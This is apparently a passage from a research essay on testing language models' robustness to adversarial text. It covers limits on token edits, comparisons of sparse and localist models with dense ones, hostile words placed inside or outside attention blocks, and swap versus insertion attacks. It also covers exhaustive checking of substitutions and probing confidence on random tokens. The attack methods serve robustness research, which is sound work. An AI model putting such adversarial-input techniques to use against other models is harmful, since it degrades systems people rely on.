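An attacker can't change a word by 8/255 the way they can a pixel, so a test on text needs a different limit, such as the number of tokens changed or added. The edits must also leave the correct answer unchanged. Gao and colleagues' Python tasks suit this kind of test because a program can check that a new comment or a longer list doesn't alter the correct closing bracket.

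The test should vary locality while keeping the training data and clean performance fixed. For weight-sparse models, it should compare a dense model with models at several levels of sparsity, with sizes chosen to give the same loss. For localist models, it should compare an ordinary transformer with models at several dial settings, using several training runs of each. It should also place the same hostile words inside and outside the relevant block. If confining attention helps, words outside the block should do less damage as the dial goes up, while words inside it may do as much as before.

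Robustness tests need more than one kind of edit, because a good result on one kind may not carry over to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested both word swaps and inserted content. For swaps, it mainly measured how many edits an attack needed, and for insertions, how often the attack succeeded. Training against inserted content gave the clearest protection against insertions, but it typically helped less against swaps.

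Otherwise, the rules for attacking image classifiers apply to text too. When the set of possible edits is small, the tester can also check every version. If five words in a sentence each have eight acceptable substitutes, there are $9^5 = 59{,}049$ versions, and a model that gets them all right is provably robust to those substitutions. With 20 such words there are about $10^{19}$ versions, too many to check, so a guarantee would need a mathematical bound like the one *S-GBT* (2026) develops for word substitutions.

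Confidence on meaningless text needs a separate test, which neither line of work has reported. Researchers could give each model random or shuffled tokens, record the highest probability it assigns to any next token, and then search for sequences that raise that probability. They would need to compare local and dense models on the same strings, because some confidence is legitimate even on random text, such as when a string contains an opening quotation mark that needs closing.
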